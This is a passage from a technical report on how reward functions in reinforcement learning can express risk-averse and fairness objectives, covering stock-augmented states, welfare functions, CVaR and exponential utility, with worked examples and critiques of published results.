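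They leave open whether the theorem needs the condition on γ, and add that practitioners typically use 0.9 or more. Some such condition is necessary, as an example with γ = 0.25 shows. Suppose the three steps are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. When two runs first differ, they differ by at least 0.5, and all later rounds together can change the comparison by at most 1/3 on the same scale, so that first difference decides which run has the higher return. The same is true if the steps are worth 0, 0.6 and 1, where the smallest difference is 0.4. These two rewards therefore rank all runs alike, but neither is an affine transformation of the other. Similar pairs exist for every γ below 1/3, which leaves the range from 1/3 to 0.5 unsettled.

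This gap doesn't help a cautious designer. Skalse and Abate derive four corollaries from the theorem, and these rule out exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility for any reward that distinguishes between policies. For quadratic utility, they consider only returns in the range where the function is rising. They state the corollaries for discount factors of at least 0.5, but the equation with two good and two bad steps excludes the same functions at lower discount factors.

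As with max-min, their informal explanation is memory: whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on the return so far. This is true of the square root. Suppose the agent can have 1 for certain or an even chance of 2.5 and nothing. With a total of 0 so far, the certain option scores 1 and the gamble 0.79. With a total of 8, the certain option scores 3 and the gamble 3.03, so the gamble is now better. Under exponential utility without discounting, the total so far never changes which option is better, which lets planners optimise it by working backwards. Still, no Markov reward adds up to it, so memory cannot be the whole explanation. The more basic obstacle is that a curved function of the total does not add up across steps the way rewards do.

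### Runs that cannot happen

"All conceivable runs" means every infinite sequence of state-action pairs, including sequences that the environment makes impossible. For example, a sequence in which a reservoir is empty on even days and overflowing on odd days counts as a run. Theorem 1 assumes a fixed environment, whereas Theorem 2 does not involve the transition probabilities.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards can express more if only feasible runs count, as in tree-shaped environments, where the agent never returns to an earlier state. They defend counting infeasible runs too, because designers would otherwise need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct the reward, which defeats the point of reinforcement learning. Such a reward would also no longer produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

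This is a good reason if the agent has to work in places its designers have not seen, but a weaker one if they train and use it in a single simulator they wrote themselves. However, ruling out the standard utility functions takes far fewer runs than the theorem assumes. An environment only has to offer the same choice between a good and a bad step twice, without the first choice affecting the second. Many ordinary tasks come close to this, such as making deliveries with a robot that returns to the same depot after each trip.

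### Being cautious at every step

The same obstacle applies to outcome fairness between several parties. Network engineers often use a family of functions called α-fairness, which *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) defines as

U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or ln x if α = 1

The sum of these power and logarithmic functions over the users ranks returns exactly as the power mean with p = 1 − α does. If some steps change only A's return, the earlier equation applies to A's term alone, so for any α above 0, no Markov reward adds up to that sum.

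The common shortcut of applying the concave function to each step's reward and adding up the results gives an ordinary Markov reward, but it changes the agent's aim. Suppose each step is worth either 0 or 1. The square root leaves both values unchanged, so the shortcut has no effect. The agent is still indifferent between one certain success and an even chance of two successes or none, although the expected square root of the total is higher for the certain success (1 versus 0.71).

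The shortcut favours rewards that are spread evenly over time, even when there is no risk. Rewards of 4, 0, 0, 0 and rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 have the same total, but the square roots add up to 2 for the first and 4 for the second.

With several parties, the shortcut penalises taking turns, just as adding up the minimum at each step did. If an agent alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) for ten steps, the product of the parties' totals is 25, but the product of their rewards is 0 at every step. A policy that gives both parties 0.1 at every step scores 0.01 per step, or 0.1 overall, so it ranks higher even though each party finishes with 1 instead of 5.

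Always favouring A also scores 0 at every step, so with only one number per step, the sequence is the same whether the agent takes turns or neglects B. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about scores for separate moments in general. A single number does not show who did badly, so unfairness to A at one time cannot offset unfairness to B at another.

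Applying the shortcut to the minimum can also leave one party steadily behind. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives an example in which, each round, an agent gives a cake to either Alice or Bob and a donut to the other. Alice values the cake at 0.2, Bob values it at 0.3, and both value the donut at 0.5. The lower of their two rewards is 0.3 if Alice gets the donut and 0.2 if Bob does. An agent that maximises the minimum at each step therefore gives Alice every donut, and after ten rounds she has 5 and Bob has 3. If she got the donut in only six of the ten rounds, both would finish with 3.8.

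The loss can be large. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia, 2022) compares "slot-fairness", which applies the concave function in each time slot, with "horizon-fairness", which applies it to each user's average over the whole period. In the paper's example, a controller picks one number x, up to some maximum. In odd slots, the first user gets 1 + x and the second gets 1 − x. In even slots, both get 1 + x. The second user's average is therefore 1 whatever x the controller picks.

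With logarithmic utility, horizon-fairness sets x to its maximum of 3, and the users average 4 and 1. Slot-fairness sets x to 0.5, because a larger value would leave the second user with too little in the odd slots, and the averages are 1.5 and 1. Slot-fairness halves the combined return and doesn't raise the second user's average, but it keeps the second user from falling below 0.5 in any slot. Under horizon-fairness, they get −2 in every odd slot.

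Whether that protection is worthwhile depends on whether the parties can wait, and a mobile phone user usually can. *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (2019) describes a base station that serves one user in each time slot, and notes that cellular networks typically maximise the sum of the logarithms of the users' average data rates. Taking the logarithm in each slot would make no sense, because every user not being served has a rate of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

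The shortcut is right when parties use what they receive immediately and can neither store it nor make up for a shortage later. If an agent distributes daily meals, two meals today do not make up for none yesterday. The concave function of each day's food then measures how much a person benefits from it, and adding up the daily values is reasonable.

With vaccines, as with meals, timing matters more than it does with data. Alamdari and colleagues imagine 80,000 doses that arrive in four monthly shipments of 20,000. One plan sends the first two shipments to country A and the last two to country B, while another splits every shipment equally. Both countries finish with 40,000 doses under either plan, but the first plan leaves B's population unprotected for two months. The product of the two countries' deliveries is 0 in every month of the first plan and positive in every month of the second,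 so here the shortcut ranks the plans correctly, which the equal final totals cannot do.

It is still a crude measure, because it also gives 0 to a plan that alternates between the countries, even though B then waits only one month. Alamdari and colleagues suggest another option, periodic fairness, which means judging the running totals at regular intervals. If the score is the smaller of the two countries' running totals each month, added up over the four months, then equal shares score 100,000, alternating scores 80,000, and serving A first scores 60,000.

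Equalising running totals can also seem unfair. In another of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. The agent may give everything to Bob until he catches up, even though Alice took nothing from him. Kumar and Yeoh propose multiplying each party's running total by a number between 0 and 1 before adding the latest reward. A factor of 0 gives the shortcut, and a factor of 1 gives the full total. If Alice received 1 at each of her ten steps and Bob now receives 1 at each of his, he needs ten steps to catch up with a factor of 1, but only five with a factor of 0.9.

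## Does it help if the reward can see what each party has already received?

A scalar reward can express outcome fairness, and caution about a single total, if it can depend on past returns. Designers add a running record of each party's return, called the stock, to the state, so that the same step can earn a different reward depending on who is behind. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) credit the idea to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, who used it in 2011 to plan against bad outcomes. Ávila Pires and colleagues extend the stock from a single number to a vector, which is needed for several parties.

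Without discounting, the stock c starts at zero and each step adds that step's rewards to it. Let f be the function that the designers care about, such as the minimum of the parties' returns or the square root of a single return. At each step, they pay the agent the change in f:

new reward = f(stock after the step) − f(stock before the step)

Over a run, these payments telescope, meaning that everything in the middle cancels. For a run of three steps:

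[f(c₁) − f(c₀)] + [f(c₂) − f(c₁)] + [f(c₃) − f(c₂)] = f(c₃) − f(c₀)

The starting value f(c₀) is the same in every run, so an agent that maximises its expected total reward also maximises the average of f over runs. The reward ranks all policies correctly, including poor and random ones, so it expresses the aim in the stronger sense.

This is a compact version of the history-based reward that Bowling and colleagues describe, which equals the change in the value of the whole history. Here f depends on the history only through the parties' totals. Including the totals in the state also solves the problem with logarithmic utility, because the reward for the same step can shrink as the total grows. Skalse and Abate's theorems still hold, because they concern rewards on the original states. In the enlarged state, the telescoping reward is Markov, so ordinary training methods apply.

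### A taxi with three moves left

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) includes an example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods, A and B. The taxi starts in A and has three time steps before it must recharge. A ride within a neighbourhood takes one step and gives that neighbourhood one unit. Driving empty to the other neighbourhood also takes one step and gives nobody anything. The taxi can finish with totals of (3, 0) by staying in A, (1, 1) by serving both, or (0, 2) by going straight to B. Every other possible total is worse than one of these for at least one neighbourhood and better for neither.

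With nonnegative weights, the balanced route scores at least as high as the other two only if both weights are zero. If A and B have weights a and b, the three routes score 3a, a + b and 2b. The balanced route scores at least as high as the first if b is at least 2a, and at least as high as the last if a is at least b. Only a = b = 0 satisfies both conditions.

The telescoping reward does select it. This table shows the payments at each step under the minimum and under Gini welfare, with weights of 0.7 on the smaller total and 0.3 on the larger:

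| Route | Final stock | Payments, minimum | Payments, Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rides in A | (3, 0) | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 (total 0.9) |
| Ride in A, drive, ride in B | (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 (total 1) | 0.3, 0, 0.7 (total 1) |
| Drive, two rides in B | (0, 2) | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) | 0, 0.3, 0.3 (total 0.6) |

Under Gini welfare, a ride in B earns a reward of 0.7 if A is one unit ahead, but 0.3 if B is level or ahead. A reward that depends only on the taxi's location can't vary in this way.

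The agent has to see the stock too. On the balanced route, the taxi is in A at the start of two steps, and it should take a ride the first time and leave the second time. A policy that sees only the location must take a ride in A with the same probability p both times. It therefore completes the balanced route with probability at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, so its average minimum is also at most 0.25. A policy that sees the stock gets a minimum of 1 every time.

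In the taxi example, a clock would work as well as the stock, because nothing is random. Fan and colleagues give a case where only the stock helps. One of n users, drawn at random, receives one unit. Later, the agent gives one unit to every user except one of its choice. If it leaves out the user who received the first unit, everyone finishes with one unit and Nash welfare is 1. Otherwise, someone finishes with nothing and Nash welfare is 0. An agent that sees the stock always gets 1, while an agent that can't see who received the first unit chooses correctly with probability 1/n, so with ten users it averages 0.1.

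The stock doesn't have to start at zero. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that collects apples and maximises −|c|, where c is its final stock, so the best result is a final stock of zero. If it starts with a stock of −3, it collects three apples, and if it starts with −2, it collects two. Their neural-network agent, DηN, reaches different chosen scores in the video game Pong by changing the starting stock, without retraining. Designers who want fairness across several runs could likewise start each run with a stock that records what each party has already received. A neighbourhood that got few rides yesterday would then start today behind the others.

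### Which welfare functions survive discounting

With a discount factor, Ávila Pires and colleagues update the stock as follows, where r is the vector of rewards:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁) / γ

Dividing by γ makes past returns grow relative to present ones, which has the same effect as shrinking the present ones. With γ = 0.9, a unit that A received one step ago counts as much as about 1.11 units received now. If the stock starts at zero, multiplying cₜ by γᵗ gives the discounted return up to step t.

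Their Theorem 20 states when the average of f over runs can become an ordinary expected return in this enlarged state. For endless runs with discounting, f has to meet two conditions:

- Scaling: there is a number α between 0 and 1 such that f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0) for every stock c.
- Limited steepness, which mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity: there is a number L such that changing the parties' returns by x in total never changes f by more than L times x.

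The new reward is then

αf(cₜ₊₁) − f(cₜ) + (1 − α)f(0)

and its discount factor is α, which may differ from γ. For the minimum, α equals γ and f(0) is 0. Suppose γ = 0.9, A receives a unit in the first step, B receives one in the second, and nothing happens after that. The returns are 1 and 0.9, so the minimum is 0.9. The stock goes from (0, 0) to (1.11, 0) and then to (1.23, 1.11). The first payment is 0 and the second is 0.9 × 1.11 − 0 = 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, as required. Later payments are all 0.

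If runs have a fixed maximum length and there is no discounting, the scaling condition holds for any f, with α = 1. The theorem then only requires the expected size of the payments to be bounded. Every welfare function in this report qualifies as long as its value is always finite, which excludes the logarithm of a zero return.

The theorem also has a converse. If an objective is not the average of some function f over runs, or fails the scaling condition, no reward on the state and the stock reproduces it in general. Fairness in expectation with a non-linear welfare function is one such objective, so making the reward depend on the stock is not enough to express it in general.

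Applying the two conditions to the main welfare functions for endless runs, with nonnegative returns, gives these results:

| Welfare function | Meets the scaling condition? | Has limited steepness? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | Yes | Yes |
| Gini welfare | Yes | Yes |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | Yes | No |
| Sum of ln(1 + vᵢ) | No | Yes |

Multiplying every return by γ does not change who is worst off, so it multiplies the minimum and Gini welfare by γ. The minimum cannot rise faster than the returns, and Gini welfare cannot change by more than its largest weight times the change in returns.

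Nash welfare scales in the same way, but it can become arbitrarily steep as one party's return approaches zero. It gives 0 to the returns (100, 0) and 1 to (100, 0.01), so giving B a hundredth of a unit raises it by 1. If A has 10,000, the same hundredth raises it by 10. All power means with p from 0 up to but not including 1 have this problem. Those with p below 0 do not, so a designer who wants something close to Nash welfare could use the harmonic mean (p = −1). For two parties, the harmonic mean never rises by more than 2 per unit given to either one.

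A reward can still exist when the steepness condition fails, because the converse doesn't include that condition. Nash welfare is continuous, so its payments still add up to the right total in every run, but single payments can become arbitrarily large. With γ = 0.9, if A has received one unit at each of the first 20 steps and B has received nothing, B's first unit earns 8.5. After 40 such steps, it would earn 25.8. The usual guarantees for learning algorithms assume that rewards stay within fixed bounds.

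The logarithm fails because the state and the stock don't show how much time has passed. Suppose a single party has utility ln(1 + G), and the agent can choose between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 2.5 or nothing. If the choice comes at the first step, the certain reward has an expected utility of 0.69 and the gamble 0.63. If it comes after 22 steps without any reward, discounting has reduced the amounts to about a tenth, and the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 0.110 against 0.094. The stock is 0 in both cases, so an agent that sees only the state and the stock cannot tell them apart.

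Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that the scaling condition may become unnecessary if the state includes both the discounted return so far and the current discount, γᵗ. This works as far as the reward is concerned. The designers can again set each scalar reward to f(new total) − f(old total), and without discounting, these rewards add up to f(G) for any continuous f. Knowing γᵗ lets the agent work out how much the parties' next rewards will add to the total.

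### What outcome fairness costs

Outcome fairness can leave every party with less on average, as the choice between the compromise and the coin flip showed. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, in *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, give an example in which the policies are deterministic and the chance comes from the environment. One policy returns (5, 2) or (3, 4) with equal probability, and the other returns (8, 0) or (1, 7). The average product of the returns is 11 for the first policy and 3.5 for the second, so the first ranks higher on outcome fairness. The minimum gives the same ranking, averaging 2.5 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second. Yet both parties expect less from the first policy, whose expected returns are (4, 3), than from the second, whose expected returns are (4.5, 3.5).

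Tracking the stock also requires more computation, because the agent needs a separate copy of each state for every stock it might have. Suppose it divides items worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on between two parties. Every division produces a different pair of totals, so after 20 items there are more than a million possible stocks.

A better algorithm cannot always avoid this extra computation. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising average Nash welfare is APX-hard, even in a deterministic environment. This means that, unless P = NP, there is a fixed factor greater than 1 such that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within that factor of the best possible welfare.

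Their proof turns a known hard problem, dividing m indivisible items among n users, into a reinforcement learning task. Suppose user i values item j at u. The agent reaches the items in a fixed order and chooses which user receives each one. Giving item j to user i yields a reward of u for that user and nothing for the others, so each user's return is the total value of the items they received. An algorithm that reliably found near-optimal policies would therefore also find near-optimal allocations, and earlier work had shown the allocation problem to be APX-hard.

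For example, suppose two users agree on every item's value. Nash welfare is highest when their totals are as close as possible. To find the best policy, the agent has to work out whether it can split the items' values into two groups with the same sum, which is a classic hard problem.

By contrast, fairness in expectation generally cannot be expressed as a reward, but it is easy to optimise in a small, known environment.

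### Planning with a rounded stock

The hardness proof allows the number of users to grow with the size of the problem. Peng and colleagues show that if the number of users is small and fixed, and the welfare function is smooth enough, an algorithm called Reward-Aware Value Iteration can get as close to the best policy as the designers like in reasonable time.

The algorithm relies on backward induction, which works again once the value of a position depends on the stock. Let c be the parties' discounted returns so far, t the number of steps left out of T, and R(s, a) the vector of rewards for taking action a in state s. The best achievable average welfare is

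V(s, c, 0) = W(c)

V(s, c, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, c + γ^(T−t) R(s, a), t − 1)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. The first line applies the welfare function once, at the end of the run. The second chooses the action with the best average continuation, given the stock that the action would produce.

In the taxi example with the minimum, suppose the taxi is in A with a stock of (1, 0) and two steps left. Another ride in A would lead to (2, 0) with one step left, too late for B to get anything, so the value is 0. Driving to B leaves time for one ride there, which leads to (1, 1) and a value of 1. Under the recursion, the taxi therefore leaves A. An algorithm that ignored the stock could not reach this conclusion, because the future rewards that are best on their own may not be the best ones to add to what each party has already received.

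Discounting makes the stock take so many different values that two histories rarely produce the same one. Reward-Aware Value Iteration therefore rounds each party's total down to a multiple of some grid width h after every step. With d parties, its running time is proportional to

|S|² × |A| × (T/h)^d

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment, but exponentially with the number of parties. With 100 steps and a grid width of 1, there are about 10,000 possible stocks for two parties and 10 billion for five.

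Rounding loses less than h per party per step, so after T steps the totals across all d parties are off by less than h × d × T. To choose h, the designers find how much the totals can change while keeping the error in welfare within ε, then divide that amount by d × T. The welfare function has to be smooth for this to work, because even a tiny rounding error near a jump could change the result completely.

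The guarantee requires a very fine grid. Suppose there are two parties and 100 steps, and the designers want the sum of ln(1 + vᵢ) to within 0.1. This function never rises faster than the total return, so a grid width of 0.1/200 = 0.0005 is enough. That gives 200,000 possible values for each party, or 40 billion pairs. Peng and colleagues used much coarser grids. They also ran the calculations in parallel on a graphics processor, which was about 560 times as fast as their ordinary processor.

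The algorithm requires the environment's transition probabilities as input. For unknown environments, Peng and colleagues combine it with a method that explores until it has reliable statistics for enough states, and they prove a similar guarantee. The time this takes also grows exponentially with the number of parties.

### Experiments with one agent

Fan and colleagues introduced Welfare Q-learning in 2023 as an early attempt to learn such policies by trial and error. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated future return for each action in each state, and Welfare Q-learning replaces each estimate with a vector that has one estimate per party. The agent adds each action's vector, appropriately discounted, to its stock and picks the action that gives the highest welfare.

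However, the method leaves out the stock when it updates the table. The update is calculated as if the agent will later choose whichever future is fairest on its own, so the table underestimates what an agent could achieve by continuing to compensate for the past. Fan and colleagues also state that the table always converges, but their proof relies on the false claim that two nearly identical tables remain nearly identical after an update. Suppose one table contains the futures (4.01, 1) and (1, 4), and the other contains (4, 1) and (1, 4.01). No entry differs by more than 0.01, but Nash welfare is highest for (4.01, 1) in the first table and (1, 4.01) in the second, and these futures differ by 3.01 for each party.

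Fan and colleagues tested the method in two simulated grid worlds, averaging over 50 runs. In one, a taxi served several queues of passengers, and in the other, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords. Welfare Q-learning achieved higher average Nash welfare than the best weighted sum they could find and a rotation that served each party in turn for a fixed number of steps. It also beat an agent that used the same table but ignored the stock, which is the most direct evidence that using the stock helped. When they raised the value of swords to 50 in the gathering task, the weighted-sum agent switched to swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent kept roughly the same balance.

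Peng and colleagues later compared Reward-Aware Value Iteration with these methods on a 15 × 15 taxi grid with runs of 100 steps and no discounting. They used ten random initialisations. The table shows the average welfare per run:

| Method | Nash, 2 parties | Nash, 5 parties | Minimum, 2 parties | Minimum, 5 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-Aware Value Iteration | 7.56 | 2.31 | 3.00 | 1.70 |
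| Planned rotation between parties | 6.41 | 0 | 4.07 | 0 |
| Welfare Q-learning | 5.34 | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equal-weight sum always left at least one party with nothing. The rotation did well with two parties but failed with five, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its fixed turn length. The comparison favours the new algorithm somewhat, because it knew the environment in advance while Welfare Q-learning had to learn from experience.

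The new algorithm also missed some better policies. With two parties, it achieved a minimum of 3.00, while the rotation achieved 4.07. The algorithm itself found a policy with an even higher minimum when Peng and colleagues had it maximise the power mean with p = −10 instead of the minimum. That policy scored 5.28 on the power mean, which for two parties is never more than about 7% above the minimum, so its average minimum must have been at least 4.9. The theory does not rule out such failures, because the experiments used a grid width of 1, much coarser than the guarantee requires.

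The same algorithm can also produce cautious behavior. In another grid world, an agent collected resources among enemies, with a penalty that grew as the cube of any damage beyond 2 units. Reward-Aware Value Iteration scored 3.40 on average, compared with 1.44 for the best alternative. Because the penalty depends on the total damage in a run, the agent can take a small risk early on and become more careful once the damage reaches 2 units.

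Tables are impractical for large environments, so other researchers give the accumulated returns to a neural network as an extra input. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks with and without this input in three simulated tasks, using five random seeds for each.

One task was to manage sea otters and the endangered abalone they eat, with each species' population density as its reward. The network given accumulated returns achieved higher Gini welfare than the one without them. The difference was less clear in hypervolume, which measures how good and how varied a method's policies are. The network with accumulated returns scored 23,400, and the one without scored 22,200, with a reported margin of ±1,900.

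This is modest evidence for the stock. In the resource-gathering task, the ordinary state already included the number of each resource collected, so the network without accumulated returns had much of the same information. Siddique and colleagues also define their aim as the Gini welfare of expected returns. For that aim, memory can improve on deterministic policies that see only the state, but not on the best stochastic policies that do. Their third method, which added random choices, achieved the highest welfare.

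### Several agents with one stock

The stock is harder to use when several agents work together, because each may know only what it has delivered itself. *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that deliver resources to different types of household. Each type counts as a party, and the welfare of a run is the product of the types' returns. The paper's main method lets every agent see the team's accumulated returns. After each run, it makes the actions taken in that run more likely if the run's welfare was high.

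In one task, three agents could make nine deliveries to three types of household. An equal split of (3, 3, 3) scores 27, (4, 3, 2) scores 24 and (4, 4, 1) scores 16. The method averaged about 25, with some discounting. Chouaki and colleagues conclude that the learned policies must have been fair, since no unequal split scores more than 24. But the average alone shows only that at least about a third of runs ended in an equal split, because it would also be 25 if a third of the runs scored 27 and the rest scored 24.

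When welfare is the minimum or the product of what the parties have received, a telescoping reward is zero until every party has received something, so an untrained agent has little to learn from. Giving the whole welfare as a reward at the end of the run is simpler but delays the feedback further. Chouaki and colleagues tried this with a standard algorithm, which failed to learn a useful policy.

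But the delay may not be the reason, because their successful method also evaluates every action by the welfare of the complete run. Unlike that method, the failed one used critics, networks that predict future returns. Another method with a separate critic for each agent also failed to improve on its initial policy, even though its agents could see the accumulated returns. Chouaki and colleagues suspect that these critics cannot predict the returns correctly because each one observes only its own agent, while the result depends on what all the agents do.

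A gathering task with two agents, three resources and random rewards tested the value of the stock more directly. Agents that saw the team's full accumulated returns did best, and agents that saw none did worst. A third group tracked their own returns and exchanged totals with their teammate when it was within range. Their information was sometimes out of date, and their results fell between those of the other two groups.

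## Can an agent be trained on its worst outcomes?

Averaging a welfare or utility function over runs lets good runs make up for bad ones. So, under outcome fairness, an even chance of the returns (1, 1) or (1, 0) for A and B can beat a certain (0.4, 0.4). Designers who care mainly about the bad runs can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction τ of runs.

If an agent's return is −1, 2, 2 or 2, each with probability 1/4, then CVaR at τ = 0.5 averages the worst half of the outcomes, −1 and 2, which gives 0.5. At τ = 0.25 it is −1, and at τ = 1 it is the expected return, 1.25, so a lower τ means more caution. With several parties, designers can apply CVaR to the lowest return any party gets in each run. At τ = 0.5, the option that neglects B in half the runs scores 0, while an option that always gives (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4.

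CVaR is not the average of any function of the return, because it breaks the independence axiom. Ávila Pires and colleagues show this by comparing a certain return of 0 with a coin flip between −1 and 2, and then mixing each of them half-and-half with a certain 2:

| Option | CVaR at τ = 0.5 | CVaR after mixing with a certain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between −1 and 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

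The guaranteed 0 ranks higher before the mixing and lower after it. A ranking by expected sum of rewards can't reverse this way, even if the rewards depend on the whole history. So, in general, no reward ranks all policies by their CVaR.

### Training on a shortfall

There is a way round this, for which Bäuerle and Ott introduced the stock. It uses a second formula for CVaR, where b is a threshold:

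CVaR(G) = the highest value, over all b, of b − E[max(b − G, 0)] / τ

The expectation is the expected shortfall, the average amount by which the return falls below the threshold b. For the four returns −1, 2, 2 and 2 at τ = 0.5, a threshold of 1 gives 0, a threshold of 2 gives 0.5 and a threshold of 3 gives −0.5. The highest value, 0.5, is the CVaR. The best threshold always lies at the edge of the worst fraction τ of runs.

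To find the best policy and threshold together, the designers can first find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for each threshold, then keep the threshold whose policy gives the highest value in the formula. The first step is an ordinary expected utility problem, which a reward on the state and the stock can express. The stock starts at −b, and the agent earns the change in min(stock, 0) at each step. With a threshold of 2, the first two units earn 1 each and the third earns nothing. The function min(stock, 0) meets both conditions for discounting, so the method also works for endless runs.

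*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) applies the same trick to a family of risk measures called optimised certainty equivalents. Each is the highest value, over all b, of b + E[u(G − b)] for some concave function u. CVaR uses u(x) = min(x, 0)/τ, although the paper swaps the two cases of this function. For returns within a limited range, the family also includes the average return minus half the variance.

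The reward expresses CVaR only in the weaker sense. At the right threshold, a policy with the highest CVaR is optimal, but the reward can misrank the other policies. With a threshold of 2, the guaranteed 0 has a shortfall of 2 and the coin flip between −1 and 2 has an expected shortfall of 1.5, so the reward ranks the coin flip higher even though its CVaR is lower. The right threshold also depends on what the environment allows, so designers cannot set it in advance.

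Small training errors matter more at low τ, because the formula divides the shortfall by τ. For example, a gamble that returns −1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise has an expected shortfall below 0 that is only 0.1 larger than that of a certain 0, but at τ = 0.1 its CVaR is lower by 1. Ávila Pires and colleagues state that a policy within ε of the smallest expected shortfall comes within 4ε of the best CVaR, if the designers also search thresholds at intervals of ε. This bound omits the division by τ, and the gamble is a counterexample, because with ε = 0.1 the bound allows a CVaR gap of at most 0.4, but the actual gap is 1.

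Even this method fails for some cautious aims. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider a rule that scores a policy 1 if it never produces a negative return and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a 1% chance of a loss is as bad as a certain loss, and no reward reproduces that ranking. If runs have a fixed length and no discounting, a planner can still optimise the rule exactly by tracking the stock and the full distribution of future returns.

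### Plans that change halfway

With the same numbers that break independence, an agent that maximizes CVaR can also abandon its own plan. Suppose a run starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, the return is 2. On tails, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble on −1 or 2 with equal odds. At τ = 0.5, the CVaR of the whole run is 0.5 if the agent plans to gamble and 0 if it plans to take the certain 0, so it plans to gamble. But if the coin comes up tails and the agent recalculates CVaR from that point, the gamble scores −1 and the certain 0 scores 0, so it takes the 0.

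Before the toss, the worst half of all runs are those that come up tails. CVaR averages the outcomes in that half, which gives 0.5 for the gamble. After tails, the agent considers only the worst half of the outcomes that are still possible, which for the gamble is −1.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a problem time-consistent if the original plan is still optimal when the agent solves the problem again partway through. CVaR fails this test. An agent that keeps its starting threshold of 2 still carries out the plan, because the gamble falls short of 2 by only 1.5 on average, while the certain 0 falls short by 2. Some papers call this behaviour time-consistent too, since the agent sticks to the objective it had at the start. Whether that is wise depends on whom the agent serves, since someone who sees only the runs that come up tails might well prefer the certain 0.

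The alternative is to apply the risk measure at every step, to the value of everything that comes after. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) calls risk measures applied this way dynamic, and calls those applied once to the whole return static. In the coin-toss example, an agent using the dynamic version plans from the start to take the certain 0 after tails, and does so. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that for every risk measure in their family, the recursive method has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

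However, applying CVaR at every step compounds the caution. Suppose the agent flips ten coins in turn and receives 1 for each head. At τ = 0.5, the CVaR of the total is 3.77. The recursive version values the last flip at 0, the mean of its worst half, and does the same for each earlier flip, so it values the ten flips together at 0. An agent using it would therefore accept a certain 0.1 in place of the ten flips. If the agent learned all ten results at once, the recursive value would also be 3.77, so it depends on when the agent learns the results as well as on the returns. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write that the static and recursive versions are equivalent without discounting, which is true for exponential utility but, as this example shows, false for CVaR.

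### Exponential utility needs no stock

Exponential utility avoids these conflicts when there is no discounting. It is convenient to express it as the certain amount that the agent would accept in place of a random return G:

U(G) = (1/λ) × ln E[exp(λG)]

The agent is risk-averse when λ is negative and risk-seeking when λ is positive. As λ approaches 0, the formula approaches the expected return. With λ = −1, a coin flip between 0 and 2 is worth 0.57. If the agent already has 8, the total with the flip is worth 8.57, so past returns never change which option is better.

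*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) illustrates the formula with a normally distributed return with mean μ and variance σ², but incorrectly gives the result as μ + λσ². The correct value is μ + λσ²/2. If the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and λ is −1, the return is worth 8, not 6.

Since exp(λ(c + G)) equals exp(λc) × exp(λG), the past return c is only a constant factor. This leads to a Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action from the values of the states that can follow it. Howard and Matheson published it in 1972. For a known reward r(s, a), it is

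Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/λ) × ln Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(λ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

where the Q on the right is the value one step later. In the coin-toss example with λ = −1, the gamble after tails is worth −0.36, so the agent takes the certain 0. Before the toss, the plan to take the 0 is worth 0.57 and the plan to gamble is worth 0.25, so the agent has no reason to change its mind.

The criterion is still not a sum of rewards. An ordinary Bellman equation averages the values of the next states, while this one averages their exponentials and then takes a logarithm. Skalse and Abate's result, which rules out a Markov reward for exponential utility, therefore still applies. Designers can instead keep the original reward and change the learning algorithm, as in the version of Q-learning that Marthe and colleagues describe.

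They also consider a planner that works backwards from the end of the run, keeps the full distribution of future returns for each state, and picks the action whose distribution scores best. They prove that, for runs of fixed length without discounting, the only continuous scores for which this planner always finds the best policy are the expected return, exponential utility, and any others that rank returns in the same way as one of these. Keeping the whole distribution therefore does not widen the choice of objectives.

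The proof starts from two requirements. The score must satisfy the independence axiom because the next state is random. Adding the same amount to every return must also not reverse the ranking of two distributions, because the planner ignores what the agent has already received. CVaR's rankings survive such an addition, but CVaR violates the independence axiom. The average square root satisfies the axiom, but its rankings can reverse because a gamble can become attractive once the total is large.

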